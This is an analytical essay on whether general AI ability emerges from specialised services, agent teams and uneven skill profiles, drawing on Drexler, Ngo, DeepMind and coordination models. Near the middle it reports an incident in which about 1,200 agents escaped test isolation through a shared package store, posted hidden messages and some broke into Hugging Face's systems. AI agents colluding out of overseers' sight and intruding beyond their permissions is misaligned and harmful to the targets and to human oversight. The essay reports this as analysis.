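Drexler's report combines forecasts and recommendations, a mix he describes in his slides as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". On the descriptive side, he claims that AI developers automate more and more of their own work and produce systems for particular tasks, and that this process can continue until AI does every task at a superhuman level. He advises developers to keep to this pattern deliberately. In his view, they should keep the systems that build AI separate from the products they sell, test stable components before reusing them, and have independent systems criticise each other's proposals.

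Drexler thinks it is fortunate that the forecast and the advice match, because companies are more willing to adopt safety measures that don't slow them down. But the advice could be good even if the forecast were wrong. If companies came to prefer general agents, services might still be safer, though choosing them would then mean giving something up. In a few places Drexler blurs the difference between forecast and advice, such as when he writes that high-level agents "will (or readily could)" arrive in a world that already has safer AI services. The words in brackets turn a prediction into an option people may not take.

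Drexler expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it, since many people want to and advanced services would make it easier. He also sees "no bright line" between a safe service and an unsafe agent. People might build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and he considers these especially hard to deal with.

### Tools that want to be agents

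One objection is older than Drexler's report. In 2011 the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky suggested that powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool in this sense calculates the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent takes that action itself.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons, the first of which is economic. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and would be happier if they didn't have to drive. Human approval also takes time. If it takes up a share *h* of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed by improving its software. Human checks may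 also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, the human players once added a lot by choosing between the moves their programs suggested. By around 2007, human errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

The second reason is that a system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question will usually learn more from the same resources than one that can't. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

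Both arguments work well against Karnofsky's proposal but are weaker against Drexler's, because a service is allowed to act. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times a second with nobody watching and still be extremely narrow. A system that chooses its own training data can be one part of a development process. Gwern shows that people will often want AI to act without asking, but it would take a further argument to show that they will want one AI to handle everything.

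Language models have also weakened the argument about intelligence. They got most of their broad knowledge from predicting existing text, with little or no action of their own. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of the report, Drexler takes this as evidence that systems can learn a great deal "without striving and acting". Gwern might agree, having called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn how to control something complex.

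Gwern made the better forecast about demand for agents, though. Drexler wrote in 2019 that the practical incentives to build general agents were surprisingly weak. Since then, AI companies have put a lot of work into agents because users want them and it makes business sense, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It). Andon Labs' test of AI-run businesses comes close to the open-ended money-making that Drexler worried about.

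### The cost of joining the parts

Ngo accepts more of the model than Gwern does. In 2019 he expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while it would be difficult to combine weak ones into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

Some tasks, such as writing Ngo's own essay, are hard to divide among services. As he wrote, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and which changed during the writing. It isn't obvious how one service could hold this impression while another wrote the sentences. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities. If a hundred services all need to understand English, plan ahead and judge what a customer probably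 means, it may take less work to build those abilities once, in a single system that does all the tasks.

Drexler could reply that a capable AI will have specialised parts in any case. Ngo agrees that it may, but he objects to having people decide what those parts are. Researchers had repeatedly found that a system trained as a whole did better than one whose parts and connections people had designed, because people don't know what the best parts would be. Drexler's model requires each service to perform a task that somebody can name. If any useful component counted as a service, the lobes of a brain would be services too, and the model would no longer rule anything out.

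Ngo also worries about whatever coordinates the services. To combine them for new purposes, the coordinator would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, which sounds a lot like a general agent. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. That answer is coherent, but it again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

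Ngo and Drexler came closest to agreeing about companies. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another carries it out, the firm has little reason to keep the executive. Its separate services may then merge into a system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others. But Drexler argues that competition puts less pressure on strategic decisions than on tactical ones, because strategy is less urgent and people have time to evaluate the advice. That may protect the executive, but only while human evaluation improves the decisions.

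Anthropic's office shop suggests that both of them were partly right. The tools that Anthropic added were separate parts with clear functions, as Drexler would expect. But a single language model decided when to use them, and it also wrote to customers, chose stock and set prices, without separate services for pricing and haggling.

### One network behind many services

Drexler's report came out at an unlucky time. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month later, and developers soon had a cheaper way to make services than training each one separately. They could train one very large network, now called a foundation model, on a broad range of material and adapt it to particular jobs with a little extra training or just written instructions.

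A shared foundation can change both the total cost of automation and its timing. In a hypothetical case where a hundred tasks each need a system that costs $1 billion to train from scratch, the total is $100 billion, and companies will automate the most profitable tasks first and others much later. If a shared foundation costs $20 billion and each adaptation costs $100 million, the total is $30 billion. The first task then costs much more, but each later one costs a tenth as much as it did before, so many tasks may become worth automating at about the same time. In practice, foundation models improve in stages and became useful for some jobs long before others, so the change is less sudden than the example suggests.

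Readers of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, argued at length about how badly this damages Drexler's model. One reader thought events had gone against Drexler, who had described a modular world of tools and products that people combine. Instead, the reader said, there were three big laboratories with three big models, and every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and, apart from the influence of its instructions, the same values. The essay's author agreed that GPT-4 wasn't very modular and that this counted against Drexler, but thought it was still "just a bounded service" that didn't coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals. The author added that human assistants can also do many kinds of work, and human work is still divided into jobs.

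They were partly counting different things. There were a handful of important AIs in 2023 if each trained network counts as one, and a great many if each job people gave them does. Drexler's forecast was about both, and he was wrong about the networks. He expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy to come from substantially distinct systems, and found it "difficult to imagine" what it could mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge.

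The shared foundation also weakens part of his advice. Drexler wanted independent systems to check each other's work so that one could detect another's faults or deception. But services adapted from the same model may miss the same problems. A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested having models from different companies check each other. This would help, although companies that train on largely the same text may also produce models with similar faults.

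Drexler wrote in his 2023 review that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He conceded that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build. He also thought general agents might be easier to reach than he had expected, and now considered their development likely. But he maintained that the abstract model fitted events quite well. In his summary, "Generality facilitates specialization": developers still adapt general models to particular roles, which makes them cheaper and more reliable.

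Drexler's 2023 account describes the AI industry well, but it reverses the order of events in his 2019 report. The report described breadth as built from narrow competencies, whereas in the later account developers start with broad systems and give them narrower roles. Someone who expects a core of general competence could easily accept the later account. Drexler could still defend a claim about organisation, that people can get superhuman work from structured groups of AI systems with limited roles. He calls these groups open agencies and argues that they are safer than relying on one powerful agent.

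Drexler, now at the research organisation RAND Europe, has continued in this direction. He introduced a June 2025 essay on specialisation in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, with the remark that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". This allows a broadly capable model to be one member of a larger system, which is easier to reconcile with the office shop than the separate services of 2019 were. The title of his November 2025 essay, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, recalls his long-standing rejection of anthropomorphism, which an admirer's guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, calls a cornerstone of his thinking. He introduced the essay by saying that every intelligence people have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about what intelligence is.

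### The model and the AI of 2026

Drexler's model has held up best on how people develop and sell AI. Companies train a model, release it as a numbered version and later replace it with another, so most learning still happens before release. AI now does particular jobs for AI research teams, much as he described, and no system has had to rewrite itself in isolation. Most customers pay for AI as a service. Drexler also predicted in 2023 that the most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models and come to work like general agents. This fairly describes how many AI agents operate.

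Drexler's account of where broad ability comes from has held up much worse. The leading systems get most of their breadth from training one network on a very wide range of material, and very little from combining separately trained narrow systems. Gaps in task coverage also look different from his description. When a request is unusual, people normally try a general model first, and it often does the job well enough that nobody builds a new service.

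Requests are now matched to services partly inside the network. Drexler noted in 2019 that attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate words to one another, can be seen as a search for close vectors. A modern language model runs this search constantly, between internal parts that no engineer specified. If those parts are mostly narrow, the piecemeal view could be right even though Drexler's forecast failed, but the pieces would not be services in his sense.

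It is still unclear whether coordination can also stay bounded. Luna, the AI shop manager, may lack a strategic element, which in Drexler's terms would be a better coordinating service. If developers have to build a different coordinator for each kind of business, his model will have got something important right about agency. If a single coordinator works for all of them, it will be hard to distinguish from the general agent he thought unnecessary.

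## General ability from teams of specialised agents

Drexler expected AI services to add up to something as capable as a general agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether this could happen without anyone planning it. Under their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general ability might first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general by itself. The agents would pass each task to whichever had the best skills or tools for it, and would divide up any task too big for one agent. The researchers point out that most safety research assumes a single powerful system, which its developer can test and correct, whereas a network that spanned many companies would have no such developer.

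### A report that no agent could write alone

Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B, which can search the web, for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. None of the four could have done this alone, so the ability to do financial analysis belongs to the group.

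Agents can differ like this even if they start out similar. Developers give a model scaffolding (instructions and software that guide its work), and scaffolding that suits one field often makes the agent worse at others.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect specialists to be cheaper. Suppose a firm needs to sort 10,000 emails a month. A leading model costs 10 cents per email and sorts 99% correctly, while a small specialised one costs 1 cent and sorts 97% correctly. The leading model costs $900 more and avoids 200 mistakes, so it is worth using only if each mistake costs the firm more than $4.50. For many tasks the cheaper model will be good enough, and the market will fill with specialists.

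This explains why companies would use specialists, but not why general ability would appear in a network first. In the email example, a single model could already do the job better. The hypothesis requires tasks that no single model can do at any price. Tomašev and colleagues argue separately that a group can get around the limits of any one system, such as how much text it can consider at once, what its training covered and which tools it can use. How long that argument holds depends on how quickly single models overcome those limits.

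Agents also need a way to find each other and communicate. Companies have begun to adopt standard protocols for this, and Tomašev and colleagues think these may matter as much as progress in the agents' skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow very quickly if the cost falls to almost nothing.

They also concede that a patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly. Skills might accumulate slowly across the network until a better orchestrator, the agent that splits up tasks and assigns them, improves the whole network at once. This matters for the piecemeal view because the network's ability could jump once its agents were well enough integrated, even if each agent had gained its skills one at a time.

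It might be hard to tell when a network of agents had become generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of tasks to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks the best groups can do, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable groups form that exchange a lot of information. Some members might be human, but if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, the network would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

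### The coder and the writer

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how teams of specialised agents might work. It describes firms whose members can be people or AI agents. A firm's competence depends on how good its members are at the work, and its coordination is how well they work together.

In their main example, the work consists of coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores 1 and 9. A product needs both, so the model measures competence by the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower score. For a coder working alone, it is

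2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

A writer working alone also scores 1.8. But a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its harmonic mean is also 5. That is almost three times the score of either worker alone, although nobody has learned anything. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would outscore any of these coders or writers individually, but not a coder and a writer working together.

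Competence doesn't determine how big a firm should be. If a firm has m members, competence L and average coordination y∗, the model sets output per member at

F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y∗ − 1)

The number φ, which Imas and colleagues set at 7/4, controls how much members gain by dividing up the work. That gain is the exponential term, which rises quickly as the first few people join and then levels off. The last term shrinks as the firm grows, provided that y∗ is below 1, because members have to split their attention between more colleagues. Output per member peaks when φ/(1+m)² = (1 − y∗)/(1+m), which makes the best size

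m∗ = φ/(1 − y∗) − 1

Imas and colleagues give coders and writers a coordination score of 0.75. The table shows what would happen to a team split equally between the two if they coordinated better but their skills stayed the same.

| Coordination (y∗) | Best size (m∗) | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |

If y∗ were 0.999, the best team size would be 1,749. As y∗ approaches 1, the formula divides by a number that approaches zero, so the best size grows without limit. When y∗ is 1 or more, there is no best size, because each new member raises everyone's average output. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold "supercooperative".

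People stay below the threshold because they have limited attention, can't easily put everything they know into words, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of an AI model might not have these problems, because they can hand over all their working notes without summarising them and can share a single objective.

### A threshold in the organisation

In this model, skills can improve smoothly while coordination has a threshold. If every member became twice as good at both coding and writing, output would double but the best team size would still be six. A small improvement in coordination, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the best size more than ten times larger. This integration threshold is in the organisation, although people who expect one usually look for it inside a single mind. No member's coding or writing changes in any special way when the organisation crosses it.

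Tests of individuals could easily miss the change. Imas and colleagues add a coordinator to their example, who scores 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. She would come last in any test of individual skill. But if she joins a team of six, the best team size becomes seven and the firm's total output rises from about 83 to 91.

Larger teams could also cover more skills. If a job needed 100 specialists, each with a different skill, a team that worked best with 16 members would struggle to include them all. The best size reaches 100 when coordination is about 0.983, so a modest improvement from 0.9 could bring all 100 skills together. That would look much like competence becoming general over a short stretch of progress.

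Output per member changes less dramatically around the threshold. As coordination rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the best team size grows 29-fold, but output per member only doubles. With coordination at exactly 1, output per member approaches 28.8 as the team grows. At 1.05, a team of a million would produce about 57 per member, only twice as much. So crossing the threshold brings large gains only to someone who can run an enormous number of agents and has enough work for them.

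The model's most abrupt change is in market structure. A growing market gains more small firms below the threshold, but above it one giant AI firm ends up producing nearly everything if the market is large enough. Imas and colleagues emphasise that this result follows from their equations and is not a forecast, and that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited computing capacity would probably prevent it.

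The model also represents coordination as a single number, although it probably includes many abilities, such as explaining things clearly and knowing when to ask for help. An AI could gain these one at a time, and the best size would still rise sharply near the threshold because the formula divides by 1 − y∗. Someone who holds the piecemeal view could therefore accept the whole model, including its threshold.

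### How well AI agents work together

Imas and colleagues think current AI agents are well below the threshold. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the other three, the agents had a leader, debated with each other, or did both. They tried these arrangements with nine models on six tests, 260 combinations in all, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and maximum computing budget.

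One of the tests, in which AI does the work of a junior financial analyst, closely resembles the example from Tomašev and colleagues. Teams with a leader succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative improvement of about 81%. The single agents looked at one source after another and didn't research widely enough, while a leader could have several agents research different things at once.

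Teams did much worse than single agents at planning in the video game Minecraft. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for teams that both debated and had a leader, and 17% for teams whose agents worked separately. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the supplies, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

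On the other four tests, no kind of team improved on single agents by as much as 10%, and some did worse. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If so, teams become less useful for any given task as models improve, although people may then give teams harder tasks. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because on a test of office work single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and teams that debated still did slightly better. The statistical model behind the figure explains about 37% of the variation in performance. The newest AI models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind today's best.

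Imas and colleagues quote the same study's estimate that uncoordinated agents amplify errors by up to 17.2 times. Kim and colleagues derived this figure from records of the agents' work to measure the extra effort that coordination failures caused. When they counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Imas and colleagues also cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that multi-agent systems failed 41% to 87% of their tasks. The causes included misunderstandings between agents, information lost in handoffs, and poor checking. These rates are hard to interpret without a comparison, because a single agent might have failed many of the same tasks.

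The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and an orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their own private information, which is closer to the network that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind. Some failures occur only in this setting, and some behaviour that would be a failure in a shared team may be appropriate here. An agent bargaining for a buyer, for example, may be doing its job well by withholding something that the seller's agent needs. Results from teams that share everything may therefore understate how hard a patchwork AGI would be to build.

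Adding agents brings diminishing returns, according to estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord reported in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). Ord found that using ten times as many agents is about as good as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). In one case, four agents matched a single agent's performance using about twice as many tokens in total. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord concludes that the main reason to use many agents is speed.

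Imas and colleagues treat Ord's estimates as a measure of coordination, with values between 0.48 and 0.68. With those values, their formula gives a best team size of two to five agents. This is only an illustration, because they chose φ to make their example concrete and the formula leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner. Ord also compared swarms by the tokens a single agent would need, which isn't quite the same as comparing their output. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for today's agents to have a coordination value near 1.

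AI companies already run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems. But Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and gives most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. Imas and colleagues report that agents trained to work as a team easily fall into working separately. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that swarms of agents will make AI dramatically more capable.

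However, there are signs that coordination is improving. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were taking cybersecurity tests that should have kept them apart. The agents found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board, where they posted 70,000 messages. Around 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about how the tests worked and didn't do the tasks they had been given. But hundreds of agents also organised a joint operation without an orchestrator, which Tomašev and colleagues had suggested might be possible.

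Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design teams of agents carefully, much as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) now thinks this was a mistake, and that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". He compares it with other cases in which newer models made elaborate human designs unnecessary, such as step-by-step instructions for planning. If models keep learning to organise work as they improve at everything else, coordination may not be a separate gain, even though "one more thing" sounds like the piecemeal view, with coordination added to a list of skills.

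### Teams of copies

Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network might all be copies of one model. They see this as an advantage, since copies are less likely to work against each other. But a network of copies would be much weaker evidence for the piecemeal view.

A mosaic needs members with different strengths. The average of (9, 1) and (9, 1) is still (9, 1), so a thousand copies of the coder have the same competence, 1.8, as one copy. They may produce more per member by dividing up the work, but they are still poor writers. Imas and colleagues likewise point out that copies of an AI model are good and bad at the same things, whereas people's strengths differ.

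Copies may also repeat each other. In a study published in 1913, Max Ringelmann found that people pull less hard on a rope, on average, when they pull in a group. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) fits the same kind of curve to his data and to results from language models that debate the answers to questions. On these curves, each of eight people pulls about 39% as hard as one person alone, so the group pulls about as hard as three people pulling separately. Eight debating models are worth between 1.0 and 1.3 models working alone, depending on the test. Debate is a severe test because all the agents work on the same question, so these results don't show how much extra copies could add if they divided up the work.

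In the study by Kim and colleagues, each combination paired one model with one way of organising it. The large improvement in financial analysis therefore came from copies of a model that could already search, read and calculate. Organisation clearly helped by letting a broadly capable model do several things at once.

Different tools and instructions can, to some extent, turn copies of a model into real specialists, because an agent that can run code has an ability that a copy without code lacks. But this creates a problem for the way Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise a patchwork AGI. Suppose a company gives each of four copies of a model one tool from the financial example. None of them can write the report alone, but together they can, so the group seems to have gained a new ability. Yet any one of the copies might have written the report with all four tools. The fair comparison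 is with a single agent that has every tool and the same budget as the group.

A network would be much better evidence for the piecemeal view if its members were separately trained narrow models and it could do a wider range of work than the best single model. But the members of the large teams that AI companies now run are already broadly capable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, so on that route general ability comes before the teams. Its authors include Franklin from the patchwork paper and Legg from the model of firms.

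## Uneven skill profiles and agency built one skill at a time

The agents in today's large AI teams are broadly capable, but each is much better at some things than at others. People who hold the piecemeal view often cite this unevenness as evidence. If a single core produced an AI's competence, a better core should improve nearly all its skills more or less together, and an AI that could answer very hard questions should also manage easy ones. AI systems often don't behave like this, so their competence looks more like a collection of separate skills at different stages of development.

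Helen Toner gives an example of uneven skills in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. The best models of the previous year got about half the answers right on a test of PhD-level questions that people can't easily look up. The same models struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice, which Toner thought her three-year-old could probably do within a year.

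Performance can be uneven within a single field too. Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which an AI rebuilds a program without seeing its code, by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs. The published version has 132 tasks based on 22 programs. AI did worst on a tool that checks and tidies Python code, and had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. These programs may be harder to rebuild than the others, so the results are weaker evidence of jaggedness than the crossing lines. Clark was more interested that AI systems could find their way around an unfamiliar program at all, which seems to be quite a general ability.

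### Why the unevenness may last

Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, says many people expect jaggedness to go away. Some think companies will soon have "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does. Others think that once AI can do AI research, it will fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner thinks they could be right but gives several reasons why AI might stay uneven even as it improves.

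One reason AI skills are uneven is that some tasks are much easier to check than others. A computer can check a mathematical answer, but nobody can quickly tell whether a business strategy will work. Toner's everyday example is planning a child's summer, when camps vary in length and quality and the child's friends are going to some of them. This doesn't take great intellect, but it would be hard to write a program that scored the result.

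Another is context. A programmer can give an AI a whole software project as text. But a colleague of Toner's manages research money through several awkward university websites, with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to call when something doesn't work. Very little of this is written down where an AI could read it.

Toner also points out that customers, hackers or enemy armies may try to trick some AI systems, while nobody is trying to trick a scientist's AI assistant. Finally, a lot of work is physical, or goes better with some physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, used to get advice in the lab from a scientist with decades of practice. The scientist could have given this advice over a video call, so by some definitions it was a purely cognitive task, but he had learned what to say by working with his hands.

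Lasting jaggedness need not make progress slow. Toner thinks it is compatible with AI eventually becoming better than people at most or all things, and with a lot of disruption before then. But she thinks forecasters are too quick to extend a trend to its end point without considering the order in which abilities arrive.

Toner makes a good case that jaggedness will last, but her case gives only limited support to the piecemeal view. Most of her reasons concern the settings where AI works, and they would apply to any mind. Even the best accountant in the world would have to learn which of Georgetown's documents were out of date. The most useful evidence against a general core would be unevenness that remains when an AI has all the information and tools it needs.

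### The parts of agency

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a new model's training has slowed down and fix it. The agent has to plan what to check first, remember what it has ruled out, use a command line, notice when a fix hasn't worked, and judge when to stop and ask for help. It could do most of these well and still fail because it is weak at one of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents succeed at the work it gives them. As reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success depended much more on the kind of task than on its length. In October, agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of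 the time at monitoring training runs for problems and only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The 54-point gap between these two jobs may exaggerate the difference in skill. If three-quarters of training runs had no problems, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 75% of the time. An agent can't succeed at writing code for running models by doing nothing, because the code has to work.

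The figures also don't show whether the two skills grew separately. A common cause could have improved both if monitoring had risen from 60% to 79% while serving code rose from 10% to 25%, but it would be less plausible if serving code had stayed at 25% all year. OpenAI's trends by task length look more like the first case, since success had risen by 23 percentage points on shorter tasks and 22 on longer ones since March. However, tasks of different lengths probably use many of the same skills.

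OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. Suppose that agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks made up 5% of the work in March and 43% in October, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% even though the agents hadn't improved. A change in tasks could also hide some of the agents' progress. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), described a change that would do this, with researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

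The September report also suggests which parts of agency were ahead. OpenAI's staff said agents excelled at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. From January to August, researchers used agents more for every kind of research activity, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. That may be because agents plan badly, but people may also prefer to make the big decisions themselves, and a plan takes far fewer words than a program.

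Judgment seems to lag as well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised their agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". The researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for Astra's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The gap in judgment may therefore be closing, but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the months before September needed at least one human intervention.

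Anthropic's agents show a similar pattern. *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A summary on gentic.news puts Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. People were still better at choosing which problems mattered and at recognising a dead end. In a case described by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then stopped to ask an engineer whether to put the repair into use. Developers can teach an agent fairly directly to ask permission before a risky step. It is harder to teach one to give up on a research idea after three weeks, because that takes a sense of how promising the alternatives are.

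Even "tool use" may be too broad to count as one skill. Toner describes a 2025 contest in which AI models tried to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini reported that the button for publishing its products was broken, along with much else. All but one of these "bugs" were its own failures to click in the right place, which it hadn't noticed. OpenAI's agents were newer and worked mostly through text, so the two cases aren't a fair comparison of models. But they do show that an agent can have trouble using a mouse and also fail to recognise it, which are separate faults.

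Some evidence suggests that agents improve at different rates on tidy tests and in ordinary work. The length of the tasks they can handle in tests keeps growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on these tests with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the test-based estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks agents could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. From June to October, the length of tasks agents could handle at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the trend in tests. Differences in how people measured success may explain part of the gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

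### How developers add a skill

Developers teach many of these skills deliberately, often through reinforcement learning in an environment built for one kind of task. An environment for repairing software might contain a copy of a program with a known fault, a command line and a set of automatic tests. The model attempts the repair many times, the tests show which attempts succeeded, and training makes the choices in those attempts more likely. Developers repeat this with thousands of other faults.

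OpenAI trained its Codex models in planning, communicating and checking their own work, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. OpenAI also tuned them to its own agent software, especially command-line tools, while its main GPT-5 models were easier to adapt to other tools. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Codex Team*, two members of the team explain how they extended training from the short puzzles of competitive programming to the work software engineers do on the job, evidently because skill at the puzzles was not enough.

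Developers can also add a skill without training the model. Anthropic lets people write "skills" for Claude, which are sets of instructions that the model reads when a task calls for them. A shop could write down its procedure for approving refunds in the morning and have Claude follow it that afternoon. Anthropic has also given Claude a persistent memory. The Decoder reports that the company suspects features like these have led people to work alongside Claude more, rather than handing over whole tasks, which would mean that a model with more skills doesn't automatically get more independence.

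These practices fit the piecemeal view well, since developers wouldn't go to this trouble if a general core supplied every skill. But a page of instructions about refunds, though it supplies specific knowledge, works only because the model already has a fairly general ability to understand instructions and apply them to customers nobody had in mind. Similarly, a training environment for repairing software may improve other skills too, and if it improves very many of them, the method is less piecemeal than it looks.

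AI models tend to improve first at checkable tasks because reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of marked attempts. A computer can run a set of tests in seconds, so it is practical to mark ten thousand attempts to fix a bug. A business strategy might take two years to succeed or fail, and even then luck may have decided the result. Human experts can mark work sooner, but they are slow and expensive, and a model may learn to produce work that only looks good to them.

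This kind of training can also turn a small difference between skills into a large one. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets a reward only for complete success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 56%, which gives the training something to reinforce. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance, that chance is about 0.16%. The model may soon master the first problem and learn almost nothing about the second, even if the two look equally hard to a person.

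### Profiles of ability

An average score hides all this, so some researchers describe each AI system with a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such profiles and ways to measure how jagged a model is.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, using about 19,500 questions from 22 existing tests. Two language models rated how much of each of 18 abilities every question required, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities because the ratings disagreed too much. One of these was remembering to do something later, which matters a great deal to an agent. They merged the other 16 into eight broader abilities, such as planning, language and social understanding,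 by combining those that the same questions tended to require.

They inferred each system's abilities from the questions it got right. Their model compares each ability with the amount that a question requires, and the difference is a margin. The margins combine into a single number, *z*. Leaving out a constant, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The result depends on how the margins combine. If strengths can offset weaknesses, *z* is the average margin. If the weakest ability decides the result, *z* is the smallest margin. The formula also allows anything in between. The table shows a made-up system with a planning ability of 3 and a memory ability of 1.

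| Task | Planning margin | Memory margin | Success if margins average | Success if the weakest decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs planning of 2 | 1 | none needed | 73% | 73% |
| Needs planning of 2 and memory of 2 | 1 | −1 | 50% | 27% |

Someone who noticed only the planning would think the two tasks were equally hard and find the system strangely unreliable. Raising its planning from 3 to 5 would increase success at the first task to 95%, but success at the second would stay at 27% if the weakest ability determines the success rate. A system can therefore look jagged without having a separate skill for every task, because many tasks combine a few uneven abilities in different ways.

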